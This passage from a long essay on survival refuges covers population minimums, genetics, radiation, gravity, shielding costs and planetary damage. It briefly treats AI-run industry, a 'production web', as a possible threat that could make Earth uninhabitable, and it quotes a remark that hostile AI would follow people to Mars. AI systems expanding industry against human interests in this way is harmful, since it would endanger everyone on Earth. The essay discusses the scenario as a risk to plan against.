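Repairs depend on skill as much as equipment. Cirillo and colleagues report that soldering experiments on the station had mixed success, partly because astronauts lack technicians' years of practice. People in a refuge would have their whole lives to practise. They could also salvage material from broken machines. Steel and aluminium can be melted and reused many times, but most plastics weaken with each melting, and a dead circuit board is much harder to turn into a new one.

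Robots could narrow the gap further. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since the early 2000s, and its production lines can run unattended for up to 30 days. In November 2025 the Californian company Figure reported that its humanoid robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory, in about 1,250 hours of work spread over months. Their forearms broke down more often than any other part. The same month another company, Physical Intelligence, showed a robot making espresso all day and others folding unfamiliar laundry and assembling boxes.

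These results are a year old in a fast-moving field, and they come from companies describing their own products. They show robots doing repetitive work for long periods while human technicians and outside suppliers kept them going. A refuge needs robots that can diagnose an unfamiliar fault, take a machine apart, make a replacement part and do the same for each other. No robot workforce has yet maintained itself like this for years. NASA's Robonaut 2, which went to the space station in 2011 to take over chores from the crew, developed an electrical fault that astronauts could not fix, and NASA brought it back to Earth in 2018.

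Refuges may not always depend on people for parts and repairs. A production web could exist only if machines could make and repair everything they use, so if one made a refuge necessary, the technology to maintain that refuge would already exist. Human-friendly AIs with even a small industrial base of their own could send in parts or run a factory inside, though the occupants would then depend on whoever controlled that supply. Without such help, the refuge would need enough people to do the work.

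### Counting hours of work

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, estimated that 110 people could keep themselves alive on Mars without help from Earth. He listed the tasks they would have to do, from farming and mining to raising babies, and estimated how many hours each would take one person alone. The total was about 58,700 hours per Martian year, which is only 16,500 hours long.

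A group can share much of this work. Salotti divides the hours for each task by a sharing factor, n^α, where n is the number of people and α lies between 0 and 1. One oxygen plant can serve everybody, so he gives air management an α of 0.7, which cuts the time per person by a factor of 25 in a group of 100. Picking fruit takes nearly as long per person however many people there are, so he gives agriculture an α of 0.3. The smallest group that can survive is the one whose hours of work per person just fit into the hours available.

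To keep the work manageable, Salotti assumes a simple way of life. The settlers grow crops in glass greenhouses with mirrors, filter their water through natural materials and do without computers, robots and LEDs. He expects modern tools to last only about ten years, so he relies little on any the settlers bring. They still have to make solar cells, vehicles and spacesuits. Salotti says only that "there must exist a way" to make the spacesuits from local resources, an assumption on which his argument depends heavily.

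The paper also seems to contain an error. Salotti allows 10 hours a day for sleeping, eating and washing, which is 41.7 percent of people's time, and removes a quarter for children and others who cannot work. But he takes three-quarters of that 41.7 percent as the time available for work, when he should have taken three-quarters of the remaining 58.3 percent. With the hours he lists, his formula gives about 250 people using his figure for available time and about 93 using the corrected one, neither of which matches his result of 110.

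Salotti calls 110 a rough estimate, and his error ranges are wide. He puts metal production at 5,640 hours for one person, plus or minus 3,800. His breakdown of the work is more useful. In a group of 110, about half of working time goes on childcare, health, culture and organisation, and only about a quarter on industry.

The assumption about robots would change this number more than any other. If robots did all the industrial, energy and building work and maintained themselves, the formula would give about 35 people with Salotti's figure for available time, and about 10 with the corrected one. A group that small could do the remaining work, but it would run into other limits over several generations.

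### Counting genes and accidents

In *Computing the Minimal Crew*, Marin and Beluffi (2018) asked how many people would have to board a spaceship for their descendants to reach the nearest known planet outside the solar system 6,300 years later. They did not consider whether the crew could repair the ship. Their program simulates each person's life, with random deaths, infertility and pregnancies, and a disaster in year 2500 of the voyage that strikes 30 percent of those on board. They ran it 100 times for each starting crew size.

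In the simulation, women may have children only between 32 and 40, and no two people who share an ancestor on board may have a child together. While the ship has fewer than 450 people, women have three children on average. Above that number, nobody may conceive until someone dies. With 50 founders, about half the simulated voyages succeeded. With 68, at least 94 percent did. With 98, all 100 voyages succeeded, though at 95 percent confidence the failure rate could still be up to 3 percent.

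In ten sample runs of the simulated voyage, each with 60 founders, three crews died out within the first thousand years and the other seven survived to the end. Each surviving ship was nearly full when the simulated disaster struck, and its population recovered easily. The simulation is therefore little guide to the effects of a disaster in the first few decades, when a new refuge would be most fragile.

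The number of births matters even more than the number of founders. When Marin and Beluffi fixed the average at two children per woman, which is too few to replace everyone who dies young or is infertile, even a crew of 14,000 died out in about 1,300 years. Under the rules, the 98 people who board would grow to about 450, so a refuge built on this plan would need room, food and power for that many. It would need about 4.5 megawatts if they lived on crops grown under lamps.

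In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommends a far higher number, 40,000 people, including 23,400 of reproductive age, for a voyage of five generations, or about 150 years. Marin and Beluffi give his full range as 14,000 to 44,000, while he puts the minimum at 10,000 in Centauri Dreams' *Optimal Worldship Populations* (2014). Smith accounts for mutation, natural selection and genetic drift (the random loss of gene variants in small groups), which Marin and Beluffi leave out. They describe 98 as a lower limit.

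By the standard formula for genetic drift, a population keeps a share 1 − 1/(2Nₑ) of its genetic diversity in each generation, where Nₑ, the effective population, is roughly the number of people who have children. Fifty such people would keep 96 percent of their diversity over a century of four generations, and 67 percent over a thousand years. Five hundred would keep 96 percent over a thousand years. Drift is therefore a weak reason to insist on tens of thousands of people for a refuge meant to last a century or two.

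Smith's main reason is safety. He assumes at least one severe catastrophe on the way and wants the survivors to arrive healthy and numerous enough to start a new society. The community on Tristan da Cunha, an island in the South Atlantic, started with far fewer people. Most of its roughly 250 residents descend from about fifteen nineteenth-century settlers. It has lasted for two hundred years, with visiting ships and a few newcomers, but asthma is extremely common because some of the founders had it.

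| Estimate | People | What sets the number | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulation of small crews on Mars | 22 | Keeping at least 10 people there | 28 years |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | Finding unrelated partners, surviving accidents | 6,300 years |
| Salotti | 110 | Hours of work | No fixed end |
| John Moore, an anthropologist | 150–180 | Finding partners in a closed group | 200 years |
| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | Genetic diversity and a severe catastrophe | 150 years |

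The figure of 22 comes from *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth*, and Moore's comes from *HERITAGE* (2017), the article that introduced Marin's program. The figures 98 and 110 are close by coincidence. Salotti's settlers could have plenty of labour and still become inbred, and Marin and Beluffi's crew could be healthy and still suffocate because nobody could repair a pump, so a refuge has to meet whichever requirement is larger. The genetic requirement would be larger with good robots, but the labour requirement would probably be larger without them, since a refuge that needs artificial light cannot use Salotti's simplest methods.

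### What frozen embryos and sperm would change

Frozen sperm and embryos could give a small population the genetic diversity of a much larger one. In July 2025 a woman in Ohio gave birth to a baby from an embryo frozen for more than 30 years. Half-millilitre sperm samples from 10,000 men would take up five litres, not counting the flasks and the liquid nitrogen to keep them cold.

Sperm alone would help less than this suggests, because half of each child's genes still come from a mother in the refuge. With N_m fathers and N_f mothers, the effective population is

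Nₑ = 4 N_m N_f / (N_m + N_f)

Twenty-five mothers and 25 fathers give an effective population size of 50. Replacing the fathers with 10,000 sperm donors raises this to just under 100, so donated sperm can at most double it. Donated embryos do not have this limit, because neither genetic parent has to be in the refuge. A few dozen women who each carried one or two donated embryos could give the next generation nearly as much genetic diversity as the population the embryos came from.

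A bank of frozen embryos would reduce the number of people needed for genetic diversity, but it would add work. A refuge would need people who could thaw and transfer embryos, and machines to make liquid nitrogen, which boils away continually. A cooling failure of a few months could destroy the whole bank. Women would still have to agree to carry the embryos, and adults would have to raise the children. For off-world refuges, it is also unknown how low gravity would affect pregnancy. A bank would be most useful as insurance for a group that already had enough people to do the work.

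### Health and order in small groups

A small group rarely faces the same kind of emergency twice, which makes each one harder to handle. About one person in a thousand gets appendicitis each year, so a refuge of a hundred people would have about one case a decade, and its surgeon might never have operated on a living person. In 1961 the only doctor at a Soviet Antarctic station had to remove his own appendix. In 1999 the doctor at the American station at the South Pole found a lump in her breast, took her own tissue samples and treated herself with drugs dropped from an aeroplane until a flight could collect her. AI could supply a refuge with medical knowledge, and perhaps with surgery, but the drugs would have to come from the refuge's own stores.

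Infections would be rarer than outside, but they would still occur. In 1969, half of the twelve men at a British Antarctic base caught colds after seventeen weeks with no outside contact. Measles, by contrast, dies out in any isolated population of fewer than a few hundred thousand people. Unvaccinated children born in a refuge would be safe from it while inside, but would have no immunity if they left and met other survivors.

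Conflict is common in isolated crews, as it was in Biosphere 2, but it usually stops short of disaster. In Mars-500, a simulated Mars flight in Moscow that ended in 2011, six men lived in sealed modules for 520 days. They finished on good terms, although two accounted for 85 percent of the conflicts the crew reported, and one showed signs of depression almost every week. In an earlier Moscow simulation, two men fought until there was blood on the walls, a Canadian woman accused the commander of kissing her against her will, and a Japanese participant quit.

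Careful crew selection does not always prevent serious conflict. In 2025 a member of a nine-person South African team in Antarctica wrote to ask for rescue, accusing a colleague of assault and a death threat. The authorities responded with remote counselling because the next ship was months away. Submarine captains keep order among well over a hundred people, sometimes for more than six months, but a navy and courts ashore back their authority, and sailors know when they will go home. The residents of a refuge would have to create their own system of authority, and anyone who rejected it would be unable to leave.

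None of these crews included children. Argentina and Chile have housed families at Antarctic bases, where children have gone to school and at least eleven babies have been born. But the families stayed for only a year or two and received regular supplies. No one has raised a child from birth in a sealed habitat, let alone trained one to take over the machines from the people who installed them.

Remote islands are a closer comparison, though islanders can breathe without equipment. Fifteen men, nine of them mutineers from the British ship *Bounty*, settled on Pitcairn Island in the Pacific in 1790 with about a dozen Polynesian women. Ten years later only one man was still alive, and most of the others had died violently. The women and children survived, and by 1856 the community had grown to about 190. In 2004 a court convicted six men on the island of sexual offences against girls, some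 committed decades earlier. Almost everyone there was related to both the victims and the accused, and the case went to trial only because police, judges and lawyers came from outside.

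## What living in orbit, on the Moon or on Mars adds

A sealed enclave on Earth still has the planet's gravity and an atmosphere that stops radiation and burns up meteoroids, even if nobody can breathe the air. An off-world refuge has to replace these or do without them, and rockets have to deliver everything its residents cannot find or make there.

### Holding air against a vacuum

With a vacuum outside, air at normal pressure inside a habitat pushes on each square metre of the hull as hard as a 10-tonne weight would on Earth. Soil heaped on the roof offsets only a little of this force, because soil weighs less on the Moon and Mars. Balancing the pressure with soil alone would take a layer about 40 metres thick on the Moon and 17 metres on Mars, so even a buried habitat needs a strong airtight shell.

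A sudden loss of pressure leaves very little time to react. In 1966 a hose came loose from a NASA technician's spacesuit in a vacuum chamber, and he passed out after about 14 seconds. He recovered because colleagues quickly let the air back in. In 1971 a valve opened too early on the Soviet capsule Soyuz 11 and killed its three cosmonauts, the only people who have died in space.

Mars has a thin atmosphere, mostly carbon dioxide, at 0.6 percent of Earth's pressure. Settlers could not breathe it, but they could get carbon and oxygen from it. An instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen this way between 2021 and 2023, enough for one person for about three and a half hours. The Moon has ice in some polar craters but very little carbon or nitrogen, so any carbon or nitrogen lost from a lunar farm would be hard to replace. On Mars, settlers would have to wash perchlorates,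 salts that harm the thyroid, out of the soil before planting.

Meteoroids typically arrive at about 20 kilometres a second, which gives a one-gram stone as much energy as 50 grams of TNT. In low Earth orbit, fragments of old satellites and rockets are a bigger danger. In November 2025 a suspected debris strike cracked the window of a Chinese capsule docked at the Tiangong space station, and its crew went home in a different capsule. Small punctures are survivable in a large habitat. If a hundred people had 200 cubic metres of air each, somewhat more than the crew of Lunar Palace 1 had, a one-centimetre hole would take about two weeks to let out half the air.

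### How soon a resident would reach the radiation limit

Two kinds of radiation matter in space. Cosmic rays are atomic nuclei from outside the solar system that arrive constantly at nearly the speed of light. Solar storms are bursts of slower particles, mostly protons, that last hours or days. Doctors measure the dose in millisieverts (mSv), which account for how much harm each kind of radiation does to the body.

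NASA allows an astronaut 600 mSv over a career, which keeps the estimated risk of dying from a radiation-induced cancer below 3 percent. The European, Russian and Canadian agencies allow 1,000 mSv, according to *A Mission to Mars*. *Evaluation of deep space exploration risks and mitigations against radiation and microgravity* puts the average dose from natural sources on Earth at 3.6 mSv a year and the international limit for radiation workers at 20 mSv a year.

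Instruments have measured the radiation dose in most of the places off Earth where people might live. *Aerospace Environmental Health* puts the dose from a six-month stay on the International Space Station (ISS) at 80 to 160 mSv. *First evaluation of wearable radiation protection for human deep space exploration* reports 1.18 mSv a day inside NASA's Orion capsule during its uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) reports 1.84 mSv a day inside the spacecraft that carried the Curiosity rover to Mars, and about 0.64 mSv a day, or 232 mSv a year, at the rover on the surface. China's Chang'e-4 lander measured about 1.4 mSv a day on the Moon.

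| Place | Dose | Time to reach 600 mSv |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's surface | 3.6 mSv a year | 167 years |
| International Space Station | 160–320 mSv a year | 1.9–3.8 years |
| Deep space, inside Orion | 1.18 mSv a day | 17 months |
| Deep space, on the way to Mars | 1.84 mSv a day | 11 months |
| Moon's surface | about 1.4 mSv a day | 14 months |
| Mars's surface | 232 mSv a year | 2.6 years |

The times are approximate because NASA's limit applies to effective dose, an average over the body's organs, and a detector reading does not convert directly into it. *Effective dose equivalent estimation for humans on Mars* (2024) uses a computer model of radiation on the Martian surface and estimates only 125 mSv a year, which would increase the time taken to reach the limit from 2.6 years to 4.8.

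The solar cycle makes as much difference as the choice of method. When the Sun is active, its magnetic field keeps more cosmic rays out of the solar system. *Crewed Missions to Mars* (2022) reports that Curiosity's detector absorbed 180 to 225 micrograys of radiation a day in 2013, when the Sun was active, and 300 to 350 in 2020, when it was quiet. The figure of 232 mSv a year comes from the rover's early readings. If the biological dose rose in proportion to the absorbed dose, a settler who arrived during a quiet period would reach the limit in about 19 months.

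Settlers would also use up much of their radiation allowance before landing. A 180-day flight at 1.84 mSv a day would expose them to 331 mSv, leaving enough for about 14 months on the surface. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* puts the dose from a round trip with 500 days on Mars at 980 mSv, well over NASA's limit and just under Europe's.

Living in the open on Mars for fifty years would expose a person to between 6,000 and 12,000 mSv of radiation. If the risk kept rising in proportion to the dose, the radiation would cause fatal cancer in 30 to 60 percent of residents. This is a crude extrapolation, because nobody has studied people exposed to cosmic rays for decades. Even so, the risk would be too high for a permanent settlement, especially one with children.

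Solar storms are more dangerous than cosmic rays in the short run but easier to block. A storm like that of October 1989 would expose an astronaut inside the Orion capsule to about 36 percent of the career radiation limit. A heavy shielding vest that NASA flew on Orion would cut this to 23 percent. A habitat could have a small shelter with thick walls where everyone waits out a storm, but cosmic rays never stop, so the whole living area needs protection from them.

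### Gravity and spin

Without gravity, the body breaks down bone faster than it builds it. Early space station crews lost 1 to 1.5 percent of the mineral in their hip bones each month. Two hours of daily exercise now slows the loss considerably, but some astronauts' shin bones had not fully recovered a year after they came home. Fluid also shifts towards the head, which leads to some swelling at the back of the eye in about 70 percent of long-stay astronauts. In some, it flattens the eyeball and blurs their vision. The longest anyone has spent in space without a break is 437 days, so the effects of living there for decades are unknown.

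Even less is known about partial gravity, which is one-sixth of Earth's on the Moon and 38 percent on Mars. Only twelve people have lived in lunar gravity, none for longer than 75 hours, and people have felt Martian gravity only for half a minute at a time in diving aircraft. In a Japanese experiment on the ISS, mice in a centrifuge set to lunar gravity kept most of their muscle, although the fibres changed type. This suggests that a little gravity helps, but a short experiment on mice cannot establish whether it would keep people healthy for a lifetime.

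A settlement that has to last for generations needs children to develop healthily there, but nobody has studied a human pregnancy in orbit or in the gravity of the Moon or Mars. The animal evidence is patchy. Soviet scientists put male and female rats together in orbit in 1979, and none gave birth. Rats that spent part of their pregnancy in orbit have had healthy litters after landing. Freeze-dried mouse sperm kept on the ISS for nearly six years also produced healthy pups on Earth. None of this shows how a child's skeleton, heart or sense of balance would develop on Mars, where gravity is 38 percent of Earth's.

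An orbital habitat can avoid the problem by spinning. The floor keeps pushing people towards the centre, which feels like weight. For a habitat of radius r turning at an angular speed ω, the strength of this artificial gravity is

g = ω²r

For full Earth gravity, the radius in metres is about 895 divided by the square of the number of turns per minute.

| Turns per minute | Radius for Earth gravity | Radius for Mars gravity |
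|---|---|---|
| 1 | 895 m | 338 m |
| 2 | 224 m | 85 m |
| 4 | 56 m | 21 m |
| 6 | 25 m | 9 m |

The minimum size therefore depends on how much spin people can stand. When someone in a spinning room turns their head, the inner ear senses a tumbling motion that the eyes do not see, which causes nausea. In the 1960s the US Navy had volunteers live in a rotating room in Florida. Most got used to 3 turns a minute within days, but 6 turns a minute made many of them ill unless the speed increased gradually. In a small habitat, people's weight would also change as they moved. At 6 turns a minute, someone walking briskly in the direction of spin would feel 20 percent heavier, and almost 20 percent lighter walking the other way.

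Al Globus, who worked for many years at NASA's Ames Research Center, and Theodore Hall concluded in 2017 that most residents could adapt to a habitat spinning 4 times a minute. That makes 56 metres a reasonable minimum radius for Earth-level gravity, but the estimate relies on tests in rotating rooms on the ground, where Earth's gravity makes the results harder to interpret. No one has lived in a spinning habitat in space.

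Settlers on the Moon or Mars cannot escape low gravity so easily. They could build a banked carousel and sleep or spend pregnancies on it, but it would be a large machine with moving parts, and nobody knows how many hours a day would be enough.

### What the shielding weighs

About 10.3 tonnes of air sit above each square metre of Earth at sea level and absorb nearly all cosmic radiation. Mars's atmosphere averages 0.16 tonnes per square metre. A habitat needs several tonnes of shielding per square metre because thin shields work badly against cosmic rays. When a fast nucleus hits an atom in the wall, it knocks out neutrons and other fragments, which can do as much harm as the original particle. A shield must be thick to absorb these fragments as well.

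In the summer of 1975, a NASA-sponsored group at Stanford University designed a space habitat for 10,000 people, now called the Stanford torus. It was a ring 1.8 kilometres across that would turn once a minute inside a separate shell of lunar soil. The shell would have 4.5 tonnes of soil per square metre, less than half the mass of the air above a square metre of Earth, because the group aimed to limit radiation to 5 mSv a year rather than block it completely. The shell would have weighed 9.9 million tonnes, or 990 tonnes per person, more than nine-tenths of the habitat's total mass.

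A refuge for a hundred people could be much more cramped. The table below is for a habitat of 20,000 cubic metres with the torus's 4.5 tonnes of shielding per square metre. A single ball would have less surface to shield, but one that size is too small to spin comfortably. Engineers could instead put half the people in each of two balls circling each other on a cable, or build a ring with a radius of 56 metres.

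| Shape | Shielding | 100-tonne launches to low orbit | Launches to a high orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball, no gravity | 16,000 t | 160 | about 1,000 |
| Two balls on a cable | 20,000 t | 200 | about 1,200 |
| Ring | 42,000 t | 420 | about 2,500 |

SpaceX has designed its new rocket, Starship, to carry a little over 100 tonnes to low orbit. To reach a high orbit, where Earth's magnetic field gives little protection from radiation, each ship would have to refuel from about five others, so six times as many launches would be needed. *Starship's real test may begin after launch* (Galinger, 2026) gives a price of $2,700 per kilogram for SpaceX's older Falcon 9. At that price, launching the ring's shield just to low orbit would cost about $114 billion.

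Launching material from the Moon would take about one twenty-second of the energy needed from Earth, because the escape speed is 2.4 kilometres a second rather than 11.2. Since the Moon has no air to slow the material, an electromagnetic track called a mass driver could throw soil into space without rockets. At 50% efficiency, a mass driver using 8 megawatts could launch the ring's whole shield in a year.

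The saving depends on how much the mining machines and the mass driver weigh. If they weigh 1,000 tonnes, landing them on the Moon would take roughly 100 launches, including the refuelling flights, instead of the 2,500 needed to bring the ring's shield from Earth. That would save about 96 percent of the launches, and the same machines could go on to supply a second habitat. For two balls in low orbit, the saving would be only half, before counting what it would take to bring lunar soil down to them. Some asteroids take less fuel to reach than the Moon's surface and contain water and carbon as well, but a round trip can take years. Nobody has yet built a mass driver on the Moon or mined anything in space on this scale.

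On the Moon or Mars, settlers could get the same protection by piling up almost three metres of local soil, and the ground beneath them would block radiation from below. An orbital habitat has to import its shield, but its spin provides the normal gravity that Mars lacks.

### Habitats the size of a county

The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill made space habitats a serious subject with an article in 1974. His largest design was a pair of cylinders, each 32 kilometres long and 6.4 kilometres across, with room for several million people. They would spin about once every two minutes. O'Neill expected crews to build them from lunar soil and pay for them by making solar power stations for Earth. He wanted to move heavy industry off the planet and give a growing population more room. As a refuge, such a habitat has a clear advantage over a small one, because millions of people could support many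 specialised trades and make most of their own parts. But it could be built only after industry in space had grown for a long time.

Globus has proposed starting with a much smaller habitat, closer to Earth. In 2017 he and Joe Strout calculated that a habitat about 500 kilometres above the equator would need little or no shielding to keep adults below 20 mSv a year. Earth blocks about a third of the sky, and its magnetic field deflects most cosmic rays near the equator. The ISS gets a much higher dose because its tilted orbit takes it to higher latitudes and through a region over the South Atlantic where trapped radiation comes close to Earth. Without a shield, a habitat for several hundred people might weigh thousands of tonnes instead of tens of thousands.

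Low orbit is a good place to learn how to live in space but a poor refuge from dangers on Earth. The thin upper atmosphere slows anything in low orbit, so a habitat there would eventually fall unless it received fuel from time to time. It would also be within easy reach of weapons on the ground. A high orbit avoids both problems but requires a heavy shield, which a low orbit does not.

### The case for a city on Mars and the case against

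Musk argues that as long as everyone lives on one planet, one disaster could kill us all. His test for a Martian city is whether it would survive if the supply ships stopped coming, and he has suggested this might take a million inhabitants. He also thinks people should hurry, because they may not always have the technology and wealth to go. Robert Zubrin, the engineer who founded the Mars Society, says Mars has the water, carbon and nitrogen that a settlement needs, and that the radiation on a round trip would be less dangerous than smoking.

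Musk has also thought of Mars as a refuge from AI. According to a 2017 article in *Vanity Fair*, he told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, that people might need to escape there if AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that AI would follow them. Distance gives little protection against AI systems that can build rockets, since machines travel through space more easily than people. Distance helps more against pollution or heat that nobody means to spread beyond Earth.

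Kelly Weinersmith, a biologist, and Zach Weinersmith, a cartoonist, were enthusiastic about space settlement when they began researching *A City on Mars* (2023), but became sceptical. They point out that Earth after a nuclear war or severe climate change would still have breathable air, normal gravity and protection from radiation, so it would be far easier to live on than Mars. They doubt that settlers could find anything to sell that would pay for the settlement. They also object to settlers having children before anyone knows whether the children would be healthy, since a child cannot consent to the experiment.

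Their other arguments are political. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries from claiming territory in space but leaves the rights of settlers and mining companies unclear. The best sites on the Moon, with ice and nearly constant sunlight, are few and small, so rivals might fight over them. A company that owned the air supply would have enormous power over its workers. The Weinersmiths suggest doing decades of research on reproduction, closed habitats and law, and then sending a large group all at once.

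Advocates of settlement reply that people cannot learn how to live on Mars without going there. For example, only a laboratory in partial gravity can show whether mammals breed normally in it. They also say that adults have always accepted risks to settle new places, and that projects that look hopeless now will become affordable as rockets get cheaper. Their best answer to the comparison with a ruined Earth is that a backup can be uncomfortable as long as the disaster does not reach it.

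The Weinersmiths have the stronger argument for most disasters, including nuclear war, because the same money would protect many more people in bunkers. Their comparison is weaker for a production web, which might leave Earth too hot and without breathable air. But they are right that research should come first. Experiments on sealed farms and animal breeding cost little compared with a Mars fleet, and any off-world refuge needs the results. Doing them first would not delay settlement, since rockets are not yet ready to carry settlers.

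Since their book came out, SpaceX has proposed a product that a settlement could sell. *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the company's plan to make AI satellites from lunar material, with chips sent from Earth, and to launch them with a mass driver. This could pay for the machines that a lunar refuge would need, but it would also put AI-run industry on the Moon from the start, so people who left Earth to avoid such industry might end up living beside it.

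### Where things stand in late 2026

About ten people live off Earth at any one time. The website Who Is In Space lists seven on the ISS and three on Tiangong, and counts 781 people who had flown to space by April 2026. Tiangong's latest crew, which includes the station's first foreign astronaut, arrived on 25 November, according to People's Daily Online's *Tiangong* (2026).

The number of crewed stations may soon fall. The ISS is due to come down in the Pacific around 2030, and Tiangong could become the only inhabited outpost in orbit if commercial replacements are late (Space Daily, 2026, *As of September 2026, humanity has two continuously crewed space stations*). China plans to add three modules to Tiangong and double its size (Jones, 2026, *China plans to double the size of its Tiangong space station*).

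NASA sent four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, the first people to make the trip since 1972. According to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026), a crew will practise docking with lunar landers in Earth orbit in summer 2027, and astronauts are due to land on the Moon in 2028. NASA also wants a permanent base near the Moon's south pole. Osmonbekov reports that NASA plans to install power, cargo and communications systems between 2029 and 2032, and to make the base liveable only after that. In November the agency chose eight companies to compete for up to $10 billion of delivery contracts.

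China aims to land people on the Moon by 2030, but the rocket and lander still have to make their first test flights, according to Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026). China plans to use two launches to send up a crew of three, two of whom would land (David, *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030*, 2026).

SpaceX has the most ambitious plans. dpa-AFX's *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots* (2026) describes Musk's goal of self-sustaining settlements on both the Moon and Mars. In July Musk said he hoped to take up to tens of thousands of people to a lunar base within ten years, though he admitted that the number was outrageous when only a dozen or so had ever been there (Folk (2026), in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*). His forecast for Mars is more modest, with an uncrewed Starship landing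 there in five or six years, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克预测2028年载人登月，未来5-6年内星舰将登陆火星* (2026). Musk has a long history of missing such dates. In 2016, for example, he hoped to send people to Mars by 2024.

Starship has made progress, however. It first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its 14th flight. On the next flight, in November, the launch tower caught the returning ship in its mechanical arms for the first time, although the booster missed its planned return and came down in the sea (Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026)). According to Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, the rocket must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly full missions to the Moon or Mars. One is refuelling in orbit, which any heavy cargo for the Moon, Mars or a high orbit will depend on.

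Launch costs have fallen by 95 percent, from about $54,500 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to $2,700 on Falcon 9, according to Galinger, who works for a space investment fund. Starship should be cheaper still, but she cautions that nobody has yet flown a fully reusable rocket frequently, and that SpaceX may not pass its savings on to customers. At a tenth of Falcon 9's price, the ring's shield would cost $11 billion to put in low orbit, which a rich government could afford. The bigger obstacle would then be the lack of a farm and workshop that could keep people alive without deliveries.

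None of the current projects comes close to meeting that need. Astronauts have grown lettuce, peppers and other small crops in orbit, but they still depend on cargo from Earth. NASA's planned lunar base would also rely on regular deliveries. Even Musk has said a self-sustaining city on Mars is two decades or more away, and his projects usually take longer than he predicts. Fast progress in AI and robotics could shorten the wait, since robots could dig, build and prepare a farm before anyone arrived. For now, if launches from Earth stopped, the crews in orbit would have several months of food and would have to come home in the capsules docked to their stations.

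## Which kinds of damage to Earth a refuge could outlast

Earth's surface is still the safest place in the solar system, but a very fast industrial expansion would make it less safe in stages. A refuge could still use breathable air and cold seawater after harvests failed, but it would have almost nothing to use if the ocean were turning to steam. The table ranks six kinds of damage by how hard they would be to outlast in a sealed refuge with its own reactor, though several would probably happen together.

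| Damage | What the refuge must supply | How long it lasts | Which refuges still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed farming, poisoned water | Food and clean water | Up to centuries, in soil | All; Earth is easiest |
| Toxic air | Filtered or recycled air as well | Mostly weeks after emissions stop; decades for some fallout | All; Earth is easiest |
| Lost oxygen | Oxygen as well | Millions of years | All; Earth is easiest |
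| Blocked sunlight | Light and warmth | Years for smoke; indefinitely for structures in space | Enclaves with reactors; off-world refuges outside the shade or with reactors |
| Extreme heat | Constant cooling | Centuries, perhaps for good | Deep enclaves for some decades; off-world refuges |
| Mining away the crust or planet | Somewhere else to live | For good | Off-world refuges, until industry reaches them too |

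### Hunger, poison and thin air

If crops failed everywhere and no river was fit to drink from, a refuge would need between 1 and 14 kilowatts per person to produce food, depending on the method, and much less to purify water. It would not have to be airtight. If the air were also toxic, the refuge would need to filter it. Ventilation engineers allow about 10 litres of fresh air a second for each person, so a hundred people need one cubic metre a second, which a modest fan can supply. The refuge would have to recycle its air only if the poison was a gas that filters could not catch.

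Rain and chemical reactions clear common poisons such as sulphur dioxide from the air within weeks, so the air would stay toxic mainly because factories kept emitting them. Radioactive fallout can last longer. In *Existential Risks*, Jebari (2014) estimates that a nuclear weapon with a cobalt core would leave an area lethal for about 60 years.

Oxygen would last much longer than Critch's story of the production web suggests. Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, estimate that the air holds 37,125 million billion moles of oxygen, or about 2.3 tonnes above each square metre of Earth's surface. If all photosynthesis stopped and everything in the world's plants, soils and permafrost rotted, oxygen would fall by only 1.2 percent. Burning all the fossil fuel people might ever extract would use about 1.6 percent.

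According to the Scripps O2 Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the air lost 0.0019 percent of its oxygen a year between 1992 and 2009, mainly because people burned fossil fuels. At that rate, the oxygen would last about 50,000 years. People would be in serious trouble after about 25,000 years, when sea-level air would hold as little oxygen as air at 5,500 metres does now.

A bigger industry could use oxygen faster, but it would need something to burn. Burning organic fuel releases about 13 megajoules for each kilogram of oxygen used. Suppose an industry released 240 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth, as much as the planet absorbs from the Sun, and got it all from burning fuel. It would use up the oxygen in

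2,300 kg/m² × 13 MJ/kg ÷ 240 W/m² ≈ 4 years

But the world's fossil fuels would power an industry of that size for only about three weeks. It would have to run on nuclear or solar power, neither of which uses oxygen.

Rock could absorb the oxygen instead, because the iron in freshly crushed basalt rusts. Using up all the oxygen would take a layer of basalt about 70 metres thick over the whole planet. At 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne, the same industry could crush that much rock in about 20 years with a tenth of its power. The powder probably would not rust that quickly, though, and electric smelting can release oxygen, since most metal ores contain it. Lost oxygen is therefore a less urgent threat than heat.

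A refuge could cope fairly easily with a loss of oxygen from the air, since it can make its own from water using about a quarter of a kilowatt per person. But its occupants could never go back to breathing outside air. Keeling and colleagues explain that the processes controlling the air's oxygen, such as the burial of organic matter on the sea floor, make a noticeable difference only over millions of years.

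### Why darkness is easier than heat

Solar collectors in space could shade the Earth for as long as someone maintained them, whereas smoke and dust would settle within years. Halving the sunlight would lower the average surface temperature from 15 °C to about −31 °C, and spreading ice would then reflect more light and cool the surface further. Refuges that relied on greenhouses or solar panels would fail. A refuge that grew food under reactor-powered lamps would lose little, and it could get rid of its waste heat more easily.

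Complete darkness would be much worse. After perhaps a few centuries, the air would begin to turn liquid on the coldest ground. A refuge on the surface would eventually need a pressure hull, as on the Moon. The sea would stay liquid under its ice for much longer.

Heat is harder because a refuge has to push its own waste heat out into surroundings that are getting hotter. Lindsey (2009), in *Climate and Earth’s Energy Budget*, gives the average sunlight that Earth absorbs as about 240 watts per square metre. To stay at a steady temperature, the planet has to radiate the same amount. By the Stefan-Boltzmann law, its radiating temperature is

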